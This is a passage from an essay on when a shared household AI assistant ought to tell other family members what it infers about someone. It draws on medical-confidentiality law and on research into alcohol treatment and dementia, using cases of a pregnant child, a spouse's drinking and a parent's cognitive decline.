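A girl of 12 needs a different procedure. Lincolnshire LMC (2023), a committee that represents local family doctors, says that in England sexual activity with a child under 13 is a crime and should always lead to a child protection referral. The children's charity NSPCC advises people who work with children to share such concerns with the relevant agencies even if the child asks them not to. These rules don't make her own father the obvious person to tell, because the man who made her pregnant may live in the house.

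The evidence in the kitchen would also be much weaker at 12. Pregnancy is very rare at that age, and periods are often irregular in the first years, so missing pads would mean little. If the assistant reported every such gap, it would send social workers to many families where nothing was wrong. It should tell nobody on the basis of the shopping alone. If she told the assistant that an adult had touched her, or that she thought she was pregnant, it would no longer be relying on inference. Trained people should then review the conversation at once and contact child protection services, without alerting anyone in the household first.

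The structure of her family matters as much as her age. Suppose the man who registered the assistant is her stepfather. In many places he would have no legal authority over her unless he had adopted her or a court had granted it, although the father's arguments about cost and consequences would apply to him almost unchanged. Or suppose her parents are divorced and she spends alternate weeks with each. If the assistant told whichever parent she was staying with, it might tell the one she trusts less, who could then use the news against the other in a custody dispute. She is in a much better position than the assistant to choose which parent to tell.

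If a pregnant teenager's father has threatened to throw her out for getting pregnant, she might need to find somewhere to stay before she tells him, and the assistant could help her look.

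## A spouse's drinking and the point at which danger justifies telling someone else

A father has at least some authority over a 16-year-old, but neither spouse has authority over the other, so the wife needs a different reason for the assistant to tell her about her husband's whisky. She has several, some better than others.

### What each spouse can claim

The wife's simplest claim is about money. If a bottle of spirits costs £20, her husband's orders have risen from about £520 to £3,120 a year, paid from a joint account. Like the father with his grocery bill, she is entitled to know the total, which the bank statement already shows, but not the assistant's guess about why it rose.

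She is also responsible for the children, which gives her a stronger claim than the father has in the pregnancy case, because here the danger would come from the person she leaves the children with. If he becomes aggressive when he drinks, she needs to protect herself too. Even without violence, living with a problem drinker can be hard on her health. Rychtarik, Danaher and colleagues (2024), in *Web-Based Coping Skills Training and Coach Support for Women*, note that people whose partner has an alcohol use disorder can suffer significant distress and use more health care than other people.

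Lastly, she may believe that she and her husband don't hide such things from each other. She might decide differently about having another child, taking on a bigger mortgage or giving up her job if she knew how much he was drinking. A husband who lets her make such decisions without knowing treats her unfairly.

The husband can reply that he is an adult, that whisky is legal and that his health is his own business. The assistant may also be wrong about him. If it is right, he has an interest in telling his wife himself, because admitting a problem usually does less damage to a marriage than being found out. She could use the assistant's records against him in a custody dispute, and if he fears that, he may never ask it for help with his drinking. But he can't expect the same secrecy when other people's safety depends on his being sober, as it will on Thursday, when he has agreed to drive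 two children home.

### Whether her interest gives her a right to be told

Most of the wife's claims are against her husband. If he promised to be honest with her, he owes her the truth, but the assistant didn't make that promise and has no obvious duty to keep it for him. A friend who saw him drunk at lunch might feel torn about whether to phone her, but few people would say she had a right to the call.

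Such a right would also have to apply to both spouses. If a wife could demand reports on her husband's drinking, he could demand reports on hers, on her sleeping tablets, and perhaps on her messages to an old boyfriend. Some couples would accept that and can agree to it in advance, but many would not, including many with little to hide.

Unlike the friend at lunch, the assistant is helping the wife plan the week, and she relies on the plan. It shouldn't give her a plan that it has good reason to think will put her children in a car with a drunk driver. This claim to be told comes from her reliance on the plan rather than from her marriage, so she wouldn't have it if she had only asked for a soup recipe.

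If the drinking never endangers anyone else, the inform-first rule leaves her deceived about something important, possibly for years. The assistant can reduce this harm by encouraging the husband to talk to her, but it can't make him do so.

### What gets drinkers into treatment

The case for telling a wife about her husband's drinking would be stronger if doing so helped him stop. No trial has tested what happens when an AI assistant tells her, but researchers have compared ways for relatives to persuade a drinker to get help.

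The main trial, in 1999, involved 130 relatives of drinkers who were refusing treatment. According to Psychiatric Times, the researchers randomly assigned each relative to up to 12 hours of one of three kinds of counselling. One group prepared for a Johnson Institute intervention, in which the family confronts the drinker together. Counsellors encouraged another group to join Al-Anon, a fellowship for drinkers' families. The third received Community Reinforcement and Family Training (CRAFT), which teaches relatives to reward sober behaviour, stop shielding the drinker from the consequences of drinking, and suggest treatment at a good moment.

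According to The Carlat Report, 64% of the drinkers in the CRAFT group entered treatment, compared with 30% in the Johnson group and 13% in the Al-Anon group, while the relatives' own well-being improved about equally in all three. *The Community-Reinforcement Approach* reports that, with CRAFT, the drinkers who entered treatment did so after their relative had attended an average of four or five sessions.

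Results in ordinary clinics have been more modest. Hellum, Bilberg and colleagues (2022), in *Primary Outcome from a cluster-randomized trial of three formats*, randomly assigned 18 Danish treatment centres to offer relatives six group CRAFT sessions, six individual ones, or only a self-help book based on CRAFT. Half of the 249 relatives were the drinker's partner. After three months, 29% of relatives who attended sessions and 15% of those given only the book reported that the drinker had started treatment. By six months the figures were 43% and 32%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

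The Danish trial is weaker than its size suggests, because only about 60% of the relatives answered the three-month questionnaire. If none of the drinkers whose relatives didn't answer had started treatment, the rates of starting treatment would have been about 17% and 8%. Six sessions may also have been too few, since earlier studies usually offered at least ten. Because the comparison group received the CRAFT book, the trial can't show how much better CRAFT is than nothing. Hellum and colleagues cite an analysis of 11 earlier studies in which CRAFT was about twice as effective as the alternatives.

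These trials don't show that confrontation makes drinkers worse. It did better than Al-Anon in the 1999 trial, though persuading the drinker is not Al-Anon's main purpose. But all the relatives in these trials already knew about the drinking and had come forward for help, whereas a message from the assistant would give the wife the news without any training. She might well confront him that evening, while he was drunk. CRAFT therapists try to prevent this. In the Danish trial, they asked each relative about violence at the first interview and taught relatives to recognise its early signs and make a safety plan. *Couple-Focused Smartphone Intervention to Reduce Problem Drinking*, a trial of an app for couples, excluded anyone who feared that taking part might trigger violence from a partner. A shared assistant that simply told the wife would skip these precautions.

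The best argument for telling her about drinking that endangers nobody else is that she can't learn to help him if she doesn't know he needs help. However, she lives with him and may already be worried. If she says so, the assistant can respond by telling her about CRAFT, without revealing his orders or slurred commands.

The assistant can also follow CRAFT's approach to timing when it speaks to the husband. It should message him in the morning, when he is likely to be sober, and offer to find a doctor or a local treatment service. It shouldn't tell him to stop drinking at once, because a heavy daily drinker who stops suddenly can have seizures.

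### Tarasoff and its limits

Professionals who owe someone confidentiality have long had to decide when danger to another person overrides it. The best-known ruling is the Supreme Court of California's *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976). In 1969, Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a university hospital in Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff. Her parents alleged that two months earlier he had told his psychologist he was going to kill a girl the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana. The psychologist asked the campus police to help commit him to a mental hospital. They detained him briefly, thought he seemed rational and let him go when he promised to stay away from her. The psychologist's superior then ordered that no one take further steps to confine him, and nobody warned Tatiana or her parents.

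The court ruled that her parents could sue the therapists for failing to protect her, but it did not decide whether the therapists had been negligent. It held that a therapist who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient presents a serious danger of violence to someone else must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that could mean warning the victim, telling someone likely to pass the warning on, or calling the police. Justice Tobriner wrote that "the protective privilege ends where the public peril begins," but the court also said that a therapist should reveal a confidence only if necessary to avert the danger, and then discreetly.

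The therapists' duty to Tatiana rested on their relationship with Poddar, although they had none with her. The campus police had no such relationship with either, so they had no duty to warn her. The ruling doesn't cover household technology, but the maker of a shared assistant has a continuing relationship with both husband and wife, so it would find it hard to compare itself to the campus police.

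Two of the early rulings after *Tarasoff* that alarmed psychiatrists concerned driving. *Status of the Psychiatric Duty to Protect, Circa 2006* (Soulier, Maislen and Beck, 2010) describes how a court held a Washington psychiatrist liable because a patient injured someone in a car accident five days after leaving hospital. In Delaware, a court held a psychiatrist liable for a fatal accident that a former patient caused 500 miles away, five and a half months after discharge.

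Psychiatrists lobbied for clearer limits, and most states passed statutes. California's now makes a psychotherapist liable only if the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. The therapist can meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell the victim and the police. Of the 70 appeals from 1985 to 2006 that Soulier and colleagues examined, the therapists or institutions won 47, the people suing them won six, and 17 went back to a lower court. In states that required a warning, the defence most often won because the patient had not threatened a specific victim in front of the therapist.

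### Medical privacy rules and unfit drivers

In the United States, HIPAA permits a health care provider to give a warning but doesn't itself require one. *Does HIPAA permit a provider to disclose PHI about a patient*, guidance from the federal health department (HHS), says a provider may disclose information if they believe in good faith that it is necessary to prevent or lessen a serious and imminent threat. The recipient must be someone reasonably able to prevent or lessen the threat, such as a relative, the police or the target. HHS's *What constitutes a “serious and imminent” threat* adds that the department will not second-guess a health professional's good-faith judgment. Giving an assistant the same latitude would be unwise, since its maker has no comparable professional record to justify that trust.

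In Britain, the General Medical Council lets doctors disclose information without consent if silence may expose others to a risk of death or serious harm and the benefits of disclosure outweigh the patient's and the public's interest in confidentiality. Doctors must consider whether they can avoid the harm without breaching the patient's privacy and, if not, how to intrude as little as possible. Once a doctor has decided to disclose, asking for consent would be misleading, so the doctor should tell the patient what will happen, unless that is unsafe or impracticable.

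The General Medical Council's *Patients’ fitness to drive and reporting concerns to the DVLA or DVA* sets out separate rules for patients who are unfit to drive. The doctor explains the problem and tells the patient to inform the licensing agency. If the patient keeps driving, the doctor makes every reasonable effort to persuade them to stop, and reports them to the agency if they won't and others are at risk of death or serious harm. The doctor may discuss the concern with relatives if the patient agrees. A licensing agency deals with whether someone should hold a licence, and it can't take the car keys away from a man who is about to leave the house, so the need for the patient's agreement counts less against telling the wife than it first appears.

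### Five tests for escalation

These rules suggest five tests that an assistant should apply before it tells anyone other than the detected person:

1. Someone faces death or serious physical harm.
2. The danger is probable, not just possible.
3. It is imminent, so there is no time to wait for better evidence or a voluntary solution.
4. The assistant can identify who is in danger.
5. No milder step would be enough.

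The first test excludes most of what would upset the wife. Zhand and Attwood (2018), in *Duty to Warn for Potential Risk of Psychological Harm*, point out that the law has focused on bodily harm and gives doctors no guidance about psychological harm. A wife who learns after ten years that her husband has been hiding bottles may suffer badly. But if psychological harm were enough, the assistant would also have to report affairs, debts and doubts about the marriage.

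The American Medical Association's code of ethics, as quoted in *The physician's unique role in preventing violence*, required a "reasonable probability" that a patient would carry out a threat. When a spouse drinks, the assistant has to estimate the chance that he will drive while unfit, not the chance that he will crash. A test based on crashes would almost never allow a warning, because most drunk drivers get home without an accident, even though the risk is high enough that no sensible parent would put a child in the car.

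Professionals don't all apply the third and fourth tests. *Tarasoff* requires a serious danger but not an imminent one, and the General Medical Council lets doctors report an unfit driver who endangers nobody in particular. An assistant needs the imminence test more than a doctor does because its evidence is weaker, and a danger several days away leaves time to speak to the husband. The fourth test mainly helps the assistant decide whom to warn. A drunk driver may also kill a stranger, whose life matters just as much, but the assistant has no way to message that person.

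If a case passes all five tests, the assistant should tell whoever can prevent the harm, who may not be the account holder. Here the drunk driver is the husband, who registered the account, so an assistant that sent warnings only to the registered owner would warn only him.

### Drinking alone at night

In the mildest version of the case, the husband drinks alone after the children are in bed, and he neither drives nor threatens anyone. The danger to his health may be serious. Three 70-centilitre bottles of whisky contain about 84 units of alcohol, six times the weekly maximum of 14 recommended in British health guidelines. But he is the only person at risk, and a doctor would normally respect an adult patient's refusal to let anyone else know.

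The assistant should raise the orders only with the husband. It might say, "Your orders of spirits have gone from one bottle a fortnight to three a week. I don't know who drinks them. If you'd like to cut down, I can help you find a doctor or a support service." If he tells it to drop the subject, it should.

The assistant should alert his wife only if the situation becomes an emergency. Suppose she is away for the night and he collapses in the living room with the children upstairs. If he doesn't answer the assistant, it should call an ambulance and then phone her, because the children need an adult. It can say, "Your husband has collapsed and I've called an ambulance." That is enough for her to arrange for a neighbour to come round, so the assistant doesn't need to mention his order history. The ambulance crew may need to know that he has been drinking.

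### Drinking before the school run

Now suppose the husband is due to drive the seven-year-old to school. At 7.40 the kitchen camera shows him pouring whisky into his coffee and drinking it. Ten minutes later he asks the assistant about the traffic, slurring his words. His wife is upstairs getting ready for work.

An identifiable child could be seriously harmed, and the car may leave within minutes. The evidence is much stronger than a record of orders, although the camera could have mistaken a bottle of syrup for whisky. The assistant should speak to the husband first, because he can prevent the danger immediately by not driving. It could say through his earphones or on his phone, "It looked as if you had whisky in your coffee. Please don't drive. Shall I book a taxi, or ask your wife to do the school run?"

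If he agrees, the assistant can ask her to take the child without giving a reason. She may guess why, but he can answer her himself. If he refuses or ignores the message and picks up his keys, the assistant should tell her at once: "Please don't let him drive this morning. He may have been drinking." It should also tell him that it is alerting her, unless he has been violent or seems likely to rush out with the child. It should leave out the three months of orders and the slurred evenings, because she doesn't need to know about them to stop him from driving.

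If she has already left for work, a grandmother next door could more easily stop him. If he drives off with the child, the police may be the only people who can stop him, and they would need the car's description and route. OpenAI aims to have a human review its Trusted Contact alerts within an hour, which would be too slow to help here.

The Thursday drive in the original case is harder because the wife is planning it several days ahead. The assistant knows about the orders and has heard some slurred speech, but it doesn't know whether he will drink on Thursday, so the danger is neither imminent nor clearly probable. A milder step is available: the assistant should message him privately before Thursday, mention the drive and offer to help him find another driver. On the day, it should look for signs that he has been drinking and follow the same procedure as for the school run.

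In the meantime, the assistant still has to give his wife a plan. If it suggested a backup driver only when it suspected the first driver, the suggestion would reveal its suspicion. It could instead suggest a backup for every trip with children, in every household. A backup is useful anyway, since cars break down and parents fall ill, and the assistant can make sure she has someone to call on Thursday without telling her why she might need to.

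### Drinking with threats

In the most dangerous version, the husband has been drinking. On the phone, within range of the kitchen speaker, he tells his brother that he is going to punish his wife when she gets home and that she won't walk out of the house again. He then asks the assistant when she will be back.

The heavy drinking alone would not justify a warning. *Violence risk assessment as a medical intervention* describes substance misuse as a larger contributor to violence than mental disorder, but most people who drink too much don't attack their wives. Here the assistant has also heard the husband threaten his wife and ask when she will be home, which suggests he may be waiting for her. It should not answer him. It should warn her at once and not tell him first, because he could use the time to destroy evidence, stop her from getting help, or go and find her.

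The message should tell her what he said and little else: "At 6.40 your husband said he would make you pay when you got home, and asked when you'd be back. I haven't told him about this message. Can I call the police or a domestic violence helpline for you?" It should keep close to his words because she knows him and can judge the danger better from them than from a summary such as "possible threat detected". It should leave out his whisky orders, which she doesn't need.

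The warning must go to a phone he can't read, and it must not appear in the account history. If he checks her phone, as controlling partners often do, a call would be safer than a message. If she doesn't answer, the assistant could try someone likely to reach her, such as a colleague or her sister, as *Tarasoff* also allows. In California a therapist would normally tell the police as well. An assistant should usually leave that decision to the wife, because it may have overheard a bad joke or a line from a film, and a police visit can make a violent man angrier. But if she can't be reached and he is on his way to her, or if an attack seems to have begun, the assistant should call the police without waiting.

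### Whether the assistant would report too much

An assistant that judges danger may overestimate it. Professional societies raised a similar objection in *Tarasoff*, arguing that therapists tend to overpredict violence and are more often wrong than right. The Supreme Court of California accepted that prediction is difficult but replied that a warning, unlike detention, does not deprive the patient of his liberty. It considered the risk of unnecessary warnings acceptable given the lives they might save. Justice Mosk agreed that the parents could sue because the therapists had allegedly predicted the killing, but he would not have made therapists liable for failing to predict violence.

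False warnings would do much more harm if they came from a company with millions of customers. Suppose that on any school morning, one in every thousand parents due to drive has been drinking, and that an assistant detects 90% of them and correctly clears 99% of the rest. In ten million homes, each with one parent due to drive, it would detect 9,000 drinking parents and falsely suspect 99,900 sober ones every school morning. If it told the other parent every time, about 92% of its warnings would be false.

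Most of these errors do little harm if the assistant speaks to the driver first, since a sober father can ignore the message. But a drunk father may ignore it too, so the assistant shouldn't tell his wife on that basis alone. It should also require a second sign that doesn't depend on the first, such as a bottle seen on camera as well as slurred speech. If the second sign were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent, 8,100 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones would remain, so 89% of alarms would be correct. Real errors would overlap more, but the calculation shows why slurred speech alone should never be enough.

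Over-reporting can also lead to deaths. Edwards (2014), in *Doing Their Duty*, compared American states that introduced duty-to-warn laws at different times and in different forms, and found that mandatory laws increased homicides. He proposes that this happens because patients avoid treatment that would have prevented violence. A comparison of states can't show which patients stayed away, or rule out every other difference between the states. Still, the result suggests that a warning system can fail even if each warning looks justified. In *Reporting concerns to the DVLA*, the General Medical Council gives a related reason for opposing mandatory reports of unfit drivers: they could erode patients' trust in their doctors.

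A company's incentives would probably push it towards too many warnings. Newspapers would report a child's death after an assistant stayed silent, but few would report a marriage damaged by a false alarm. If courts held the company liable for every drunk driver its assistant might have detected, as the early driving cases did with psychiatrists, it would have a strong reason to warn spouses constantly. California's later rule is a better model because it depends on what the patient has communicated rather than on what a therapist might have predicted. An equivalent rule for an assistant would depend on a threat it has heard or dangerous conduct it can observe now, not on a pattern in someone's shopping.

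This restriction also makes the system harder to abuse. A wife who wanted sole custody could order whisky through her husband's profile for a few months and wait for the assistant to report him. It would be much harder to fake his voice, his behaviour on camera and his refusal to hand over the keys, all on the same morning. Secondhand accusations need similar caution. Soulier and colleagues describe a Californian appeal court that allowed a therapist to be sued over a threat reported by the patient's father, a decision many lawyers and clinicians thought was wrong. If the wife tells the assistant that her husband has threatened her, it should help her get to safety, but it shouldn't pass her account to his employer or his parents as established fact.

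Such a narrow rule will miss some dangerous people. If a husband drinks in the garage, speaks clearly and drives the children home every Thursday slightly over the legal alcohol limit, the assistant will have nothing to act on and won't warn his wife.

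## A parent's cognitive decline and doubtful capacity

The inform-first rule relies on the person being able to understand the message, as a husband can understand one about his whisky whether or not he acts on it. But the 74-year-old mother may be losing the ability to take in news about her memory and act on it. In the delay model, the chance that she acts falls as her memory gets worse, so telling only her does less and less good.

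### Capacity for a particular decision

Decision-making capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a particular decision at the time it must be made. A parent might be able to decide who should read her messages but not whether to sell her house. She might also be able to make a decision in the morning that she could not make that evening.

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, which applies in England and Wales, a person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves her unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it or communicate a choice. She needs to retain the information only long enough to decide, so forgetting a conversation by the evening doesn't show that she lacked capacity in the morning. Other people must presume that she has capacity until someone establishes otherwise, and they must give her all practicable help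 to decide before treating her as unable to. Neither an unwise choice nor a diagnosis of dementia proves that she lacks capacity.

The mother's repeated questions about her eye appointment are evidence about her ability to retain information, but only weak evidence about the other three abilities. She may forget a date within minutes and still fully understand what it would mean for her son to run her bank account.

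### Unawareness of one's own decline

Some people with dementia don't recognise that anything is wrong with them, a symptom called anosognosia. Researchers usually measure it by having the patient and a relative separately rate the patient's difficulties, then comparing the ratings. Cacciamani, Houot and colleagues (2021), in *Awareness of Cognitive Decline in Patients With Alzheimer's Disease*, pooled 18 studies that used this or a similar method. People with mild cognitive impairment that affected their memory were on average 0.56 standard deviations less aware than healthy people, and those with mild Alzheimer's disease were 1.39 standard deviations less aware. If awareness follows a bell curve, the average person in the first group is less aware than about 71% of healthy people, and the average person in the second less aware than about 92%.

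Awareness of cognitive decline may be highest when the decline begins. In one long-term study that Cacciamani and colleagues describe, people with normal test scores who later became impaired had at first reported more problems than their relatives did. People with mild impairment who went on to develop dementia were already underestimating their problems about three years beforehand. The mother may therefore notice changes before her son does, and later miss changes that he can see.

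Estimates of how many people at each stage of dementia have anosognosia, a lack of awareness of their own impairment, differ widely. *Anosognosia in Early- and Late-Onset Dementia and Its Association With Neuropsychiatric Symptoms* gives about 10% in mild dementia and up to 80% in severe dementia. Cacciamani and colleagues found estimates from 40% to 91% for dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease, depending on its severity and the questionnaire used. A 2025 review, *The association between anosognosia and neuropsychiatric symptoms in neurodegenerative dementias*, reports that precise figures by stage are still lacking.

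Estimates of awareness depend on how it is defined. In *Does awareness of condition help people with mild-to-moderate dementia to live well?*, Alexander, Martyr and colleagues (2021) studied 917 people living at home in Britain. Only 9% acknowledged none of nine common difficulties, but only 11% could name their diagnosis, attribute it to a disease or changes in the brain, and say that it would get worse. A woman who says she is "a bit forgetful" counts as partly aware in this study, but would count as unaware in others if her son rated her memory as much worse. The study also left out people who could not consent to take part, so it probably underestimates unawareness. Cacciamani and colleagues note that relatives' own anxiety, depression or exhaustion may distort their ratings.

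An assistant should be slow to treat a denial as a symptom. Suppose it flags 100 older people using a test as accurate as the Japanese voice model, in a population where 10% are impaired. About 28 of those flagged are impaired and 72 are not. If all 72 unimpaired people say nothing is wrong, and so do 40% of the impaired ones, about 83 people deny a problem and 87% of them are right. If the mother blames her eyesight, she could be right too.

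### What doctors tell patients and their families

Doctors who diagnose dementia have often told the family rather than the patient, the opposite of what an inform-first rule requires. Low, McGrath and colleagues (2019), in *Communicating a diagnosis of dementia*, reviewed 54 studies and found that 34% of general practitioners usually told the patient and 89% usually told the family. Among specialists, the figures were 48% and 97%. The gap was wider in a French telephone survey, *General practitioner's clinical practices, difficulties and educational needs to manage Alzheimer's disease*. About 71% of the doctors always told the family, 8% always told the patient, and nearly a third never told the patient.

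Wollney, Bylund and colleagues (2022), in *Clinician approaches to communicating a dementia diagnosis*, list reasons that earlier studies found for this. Doctors may be unsure of the diagnosis, fear that it will distress or stigmatise the patient, or think that the patient won't understand it or doesn't want to know. For an assistant, uncertainty is at least as good a reason not to alarm the son. The doctors' practice may also reflect the fact that a relative at a memory clinic has usually come with the patient, whereas the son in the memory case only looked up the date of an eye appointment.

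Most people with cognitive impairment seem to want to know their diagnosis. Pooled results from 23 studies put the share at about 85%. *Diagnostic disclosure of Alzheimer's disease in Brazil* (de Souza, Guazzelli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 397 doctors who treat dementia, and 96% would want to know if they had Alzheimer's disease themselves, most often so that they could prepare for the future. Two-thirds always or usually told their patients the diagnosis, up from 45% in a similar survey in 2008.

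Relatives are more divided about whether the patient should know. *Criteria for the diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease* reports that the share in favor ranges from 17% to 76% by country, and that most of those who would keep the diagnosis from a relative would want to know it themselves. A son who thinks his mother would be happier not knowing may be guessing at her wishes, and he might want to know if he were in her place. The assistant shouldn't let him decide what she is told about herself while she can still make that decision.

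### How people react to the news

Doctors' fear that disclosing a dementia diagnosis will cause serious distress has limited support. *Reaction to a dementia diagnosis in individuals with Alzheimer's disease* followed 90 people assessed at a research centre, 69% of whom were diagnosed with dementia. Depression did not change significantly, whatever the result, and anxiety fell in most groups. Some people may have found an explanation easier to live with than months of wondering.

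More recent studies have examined how people react to the results of brain scans for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's disease. Kim, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Emotional distress following amyloid PET result disclosure*, questioned 75 people, on average about three months after they learned their results. On an 80-point scale of distress about the result, people with mild impairment or dementia scored about 20 and people with normal cognition about 9, after adjustment for age, sex and the result itself. The groups did not differ significantly in general depression or anxiety. *Analysis of Psychological Symptoms Following Disclosure of Amyloid–Positron Emission Tomography Imaging Results* found a similar pattern in people who had memory complaints but no measured impairment. Those with a positive scan were more distressed by it, but their anxiety and depression had not changed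 significantly more than other participants'.

These results are less reassuring about news from a shared assistant than about news from a doctor. Kim, Ren and colleagues excluded people with active, untreated psychiatric disorders, and a doctor spent about half an hour explaining each result. The participants had also asked for their results, which the mother has not done. The studies also can't rule out a slower effect on mood. In the British study by Alexander and colleagues, 39% of the most aware group were depressed, compared with 8% of those who acknowledged no difficulties. The study compared the groups at a single point in time, so it can't show whether awareness caused the low mood. But the difference is another reason for the assistant not to offer a diagnosis.

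### What adult children assume about their parents

For *Why older adults and their children disagree about in-home surveillance technology*, Berridge and Wetle (2019) interviewed ten American mothers who received home-delivered meals and, separately, one adult child of each. They described three monitoring technologies and asked whether each person would consider them for the mother, now or in the future.

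| Technology | Mothers open to it | Adult children open to it |
|---|---|---|
| Location tracking | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Activity sensors in the home | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Cameras running all day | 1 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Whenever a pair disagreed, the child favoured the technology and the mother did not. All ten children expected their mother not to understand how the devices worked, yet all ten mothers explained them correctly. Seven children thought it wasn't important for their mother to understand fully, and nine were confident that they could persuade their mother to use the devices. Three children were already considering a camera and said it would not affect their mother's privacy at all, but their mothers strongly opposed cameras because of privacy.

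The mothers wanted to be able to break their diets without being scolded, and many worried about keeping romantic relationships private. One mother who opposed the sensors told the interviewer at the end of the interview that she was in love. A son who monitors his mother's sleep to keep her safe may not realise that the monitoring also reveals who stays the night.

Ten pairs are too few for reliable percentages, and the study excluded women with signs of cognitive decline. But Berridge and Wetle cite a study of 266 pairs in which one person had mild to moderate dementia, and those caregivers also underestimated how much the other person cared about autonomy, control and even safety. In slides for a talk, Berridge (2024) adds that caregivers tend not to involve people with dementia in these decisions because the conversation is difficult, especially if the two disagree. For *Control Matters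 in Elder Care Technology*, Berridge, Porwal and colleagues surveyed 825 Americans to find out how designers could give older people the control over care technology that earlier studies showed they want.

Monitoring can also suit both parent and child. The Star's *How ‘age tech’ might help you grow old at home* (2026) describes a man who lives alone and talks every day to ElliQ, a robot that reminds him to take his pills and asks how he has slept. He calls it "great company", and his daughter says she no longer has to track everything herself. Scientific American's *How AI-powered ‘smart homes’ could transform care for people with dementia* quotes a researcher who hopes such technology will help people with cognitive decline stay independent.

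How much the family receives varies with the product. Checkwell Call, an AI voice service, phones an older person, alerts designated relatives, and keeps recordings and transcripts of the calls in a portal for caregivers (*'Checkwell Call' Is A Black-Owned Business That Uses AI To Address Challenges*, Black Enterprise, 2026). A son who gets an alert that his mother didn't answer the phone learns one thing he may need to know, but from a recording he may also learn that she is lonely or that she complained about him.

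### Early signs, with capacity intact

Suppose first that the mother can follow what the assistant tells her and plan around it. The assistant should tell only her what it has noticed, on her own phone or tablet, when her son is out. Unless she has asked not to hear about her memory, it can say, "You've asked about your eye appointment four times this morning. It's on Tuesday at ten. Shall I keep the date on your screen?" If she says she has been worried about her memory, it can help her book a doctor's appointment and mention that depression, infections and some medicines can also cause forgetfulness. When her son looks up the eye appointment, the assistant should give him only the date.

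The assistant can't treat an uploaded power of attorney as permission to tell the attorney everything. In England and Wales, a person can appoint someone to make decisions for them through two kinds of lasting power of attorney. An attorney for health and welfare can make only those decisions the person lacks the capacity to make. An attorney for property and money can act while the person still has capacity, if the document allows it and the person agrees. If the son is his mother's attorney for property and money, he may see the bank statements he needs to pay her bills, but he has no right to hear how often she asks what day it is. Rules differ elsewhere. Some American documents take effect at once, while others take effect only when a doctor certifies incapacity.

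The son's payments give him no better claim to information about his mother. If he had paid for her to see a private doctor, the doctor would still give the diagnosis to her rather than to him.

If the mother ignores the message, the assistant should normally not raise the matter again, as with the daughter or the husband. Unlike them, though, she may have forgotten the message rather than rejected it, so it is reasonable to repeat it once some weeks later.

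### Capacity that comes and goes

Suppose that two years later she is clear on most mornings and muddled by the evening, and she has twice forgotten that the assistant raised her memory with her. The assistant should now raise the subject in the morning, use short sentences and leave the message on her screen so she can reread it. Some clinicians interviewed by Wollney and colleagues ask patients to explain the news in their own words. The assistant can ask something similar, such as "What would you like to do about it?" If her answer has nothing to do with the message, the assistant should try again on a better day. This isn't a capacity assessment, which needs a person who can question her about the actual decision.

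The assistant shouldn't break the news to her every day. Cacciamani and colleagues describe evidence that people with Alzheimer's disease can recognise a failure shortly after it happens without updating their long-term view of themselves. Daily reminders might therefore upset her each time and teach her nothing. It would be kinder to keep the appointment on her screen and answer patiently however often she asks.

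She may also give conflicting instructions. If she says on Monday morning that her son must not know about her memory, and that evening asks the assistant to tell him everything, the assistant should wait until Tuesday morning and ask her again, because the delay seldom matters and she can't take back what her son has heard.

Some problems can't wait until a morning when she is thinking clearly. Suppose she has missed her heart tablets on four evenings, the reminders haven't helped, and she can't follow an explanation of why they matter. A capable adult may refuse medicine, but she isn't refusing it. The assistant should tell whoever she has chosen to hear about her medicines or, if she has chosen nobody, someone who can help that evening, most obviously her son, who lives with her. The message can be as short as "Your mother has missed her evening tablets four times this week and may need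 help with them." It should leave out her repeated questions and any guess about dementia. If she drives while confused or leaves the gas on, she also endangers other people, so the tests for escalation from the drinking case apply.

If a parent's son paid for the assistant from another city and a neighbour visited the parent every evening, the neighbour would be the better person to tell about signs of decline.

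An attorney for health and welfare may now have decisions to make, but only those the mother can't make at the time. If she can discuss her tablets sensibly on Tuesday morning, the choice is hers again. A setting that switched permanently from "has capacity" to "lacks capacity" after one bad evening would give her son decisions that she could still make the next morning, though a company might choose it because it is simple to build.

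### When she can no longer decide

The last stage begins when a doctor or another qualified person finds that she can't make decisions about her health, even with help and at her best time of day. The assistant should never reach this conclusion by itself. Unawareness of the illness is common by this stage, and *Anosognosia in Alzheimer's disease* (2014) links it to dangerous behaviour and a heavier burden on caregivers, so someone else has to receive the information she can't use.

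The parent's family will usually know about her dementia already and may have asked the assistant to watch for falls or missed meals. Alerts the family requested are not findings. But the assistant may also detect things nobody asked about, such as that she has begun reading her card number to strangers on the phone or crying at night.

Each finding should go to the person who has to make decisions about it. The attorney for finances should hear about the phone calls, and the attorney for health and welfare should hear about the crying. If the mother's daughter in another city holds both powers, the findings should go to her, even though the son pays for the assistant. Because the son looks after his mother, he still needs to know anything that affects her care that day, such as that she hasn't eaten since breakfast.

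If she never appointed anyone to decide for her, her son doesn't automatically have that authority under English law as her next of kin. He can make everyday decisions about her care in her best interests, and his claim to information grows as he provides more of that care. Doctors decide about treatment after consulting the people close to her, and a court can appoint a deputy for larger decisions.

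An attorney should see only what bears on the decisions they have to make, and must act in the mother's interests. Someone who manages her money doesn't need years of her conversations or the name of the man she rings every evening. If the bank records suggest that the attorney is stealing from her, the assistant should not report this to the attorney. In England and Wales, the Office of the Public Guardian investigates such concerns.

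The assistant should still talk to her. Saying "I'm going to ask Anna to help with your lunch" lets her object or feel reassured, even if she later forgets the conversation.

### Choosing a recipient in advance

While she still has capacity, the mother can prevent much of this guesswork by choosing whom the assistant should tell about problems. This is a smaller step than granting a power of attorney, because the person she chooses is informed but can't make decisions for her. She might trust her sister to hear that she is confused and her son to deal with the bank.

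The parent's instruction has to be specific, like any other term of an advance agreement. "Tell my sister when I can't cope any more" would leave the assistant to judge her capacity, so she can require a doctor's confirmation before the assistant acts on anything that depends on it. She should also name a substitute, since a sister of about her own age may fall ill before she does.

She can even reverse the inform-first rule. Some people would rather not hear that their memory is failing but would want a relative to know in time to help. If she chooses this freely, the assistant should tell her sister instead of her, because she has a right not to know.

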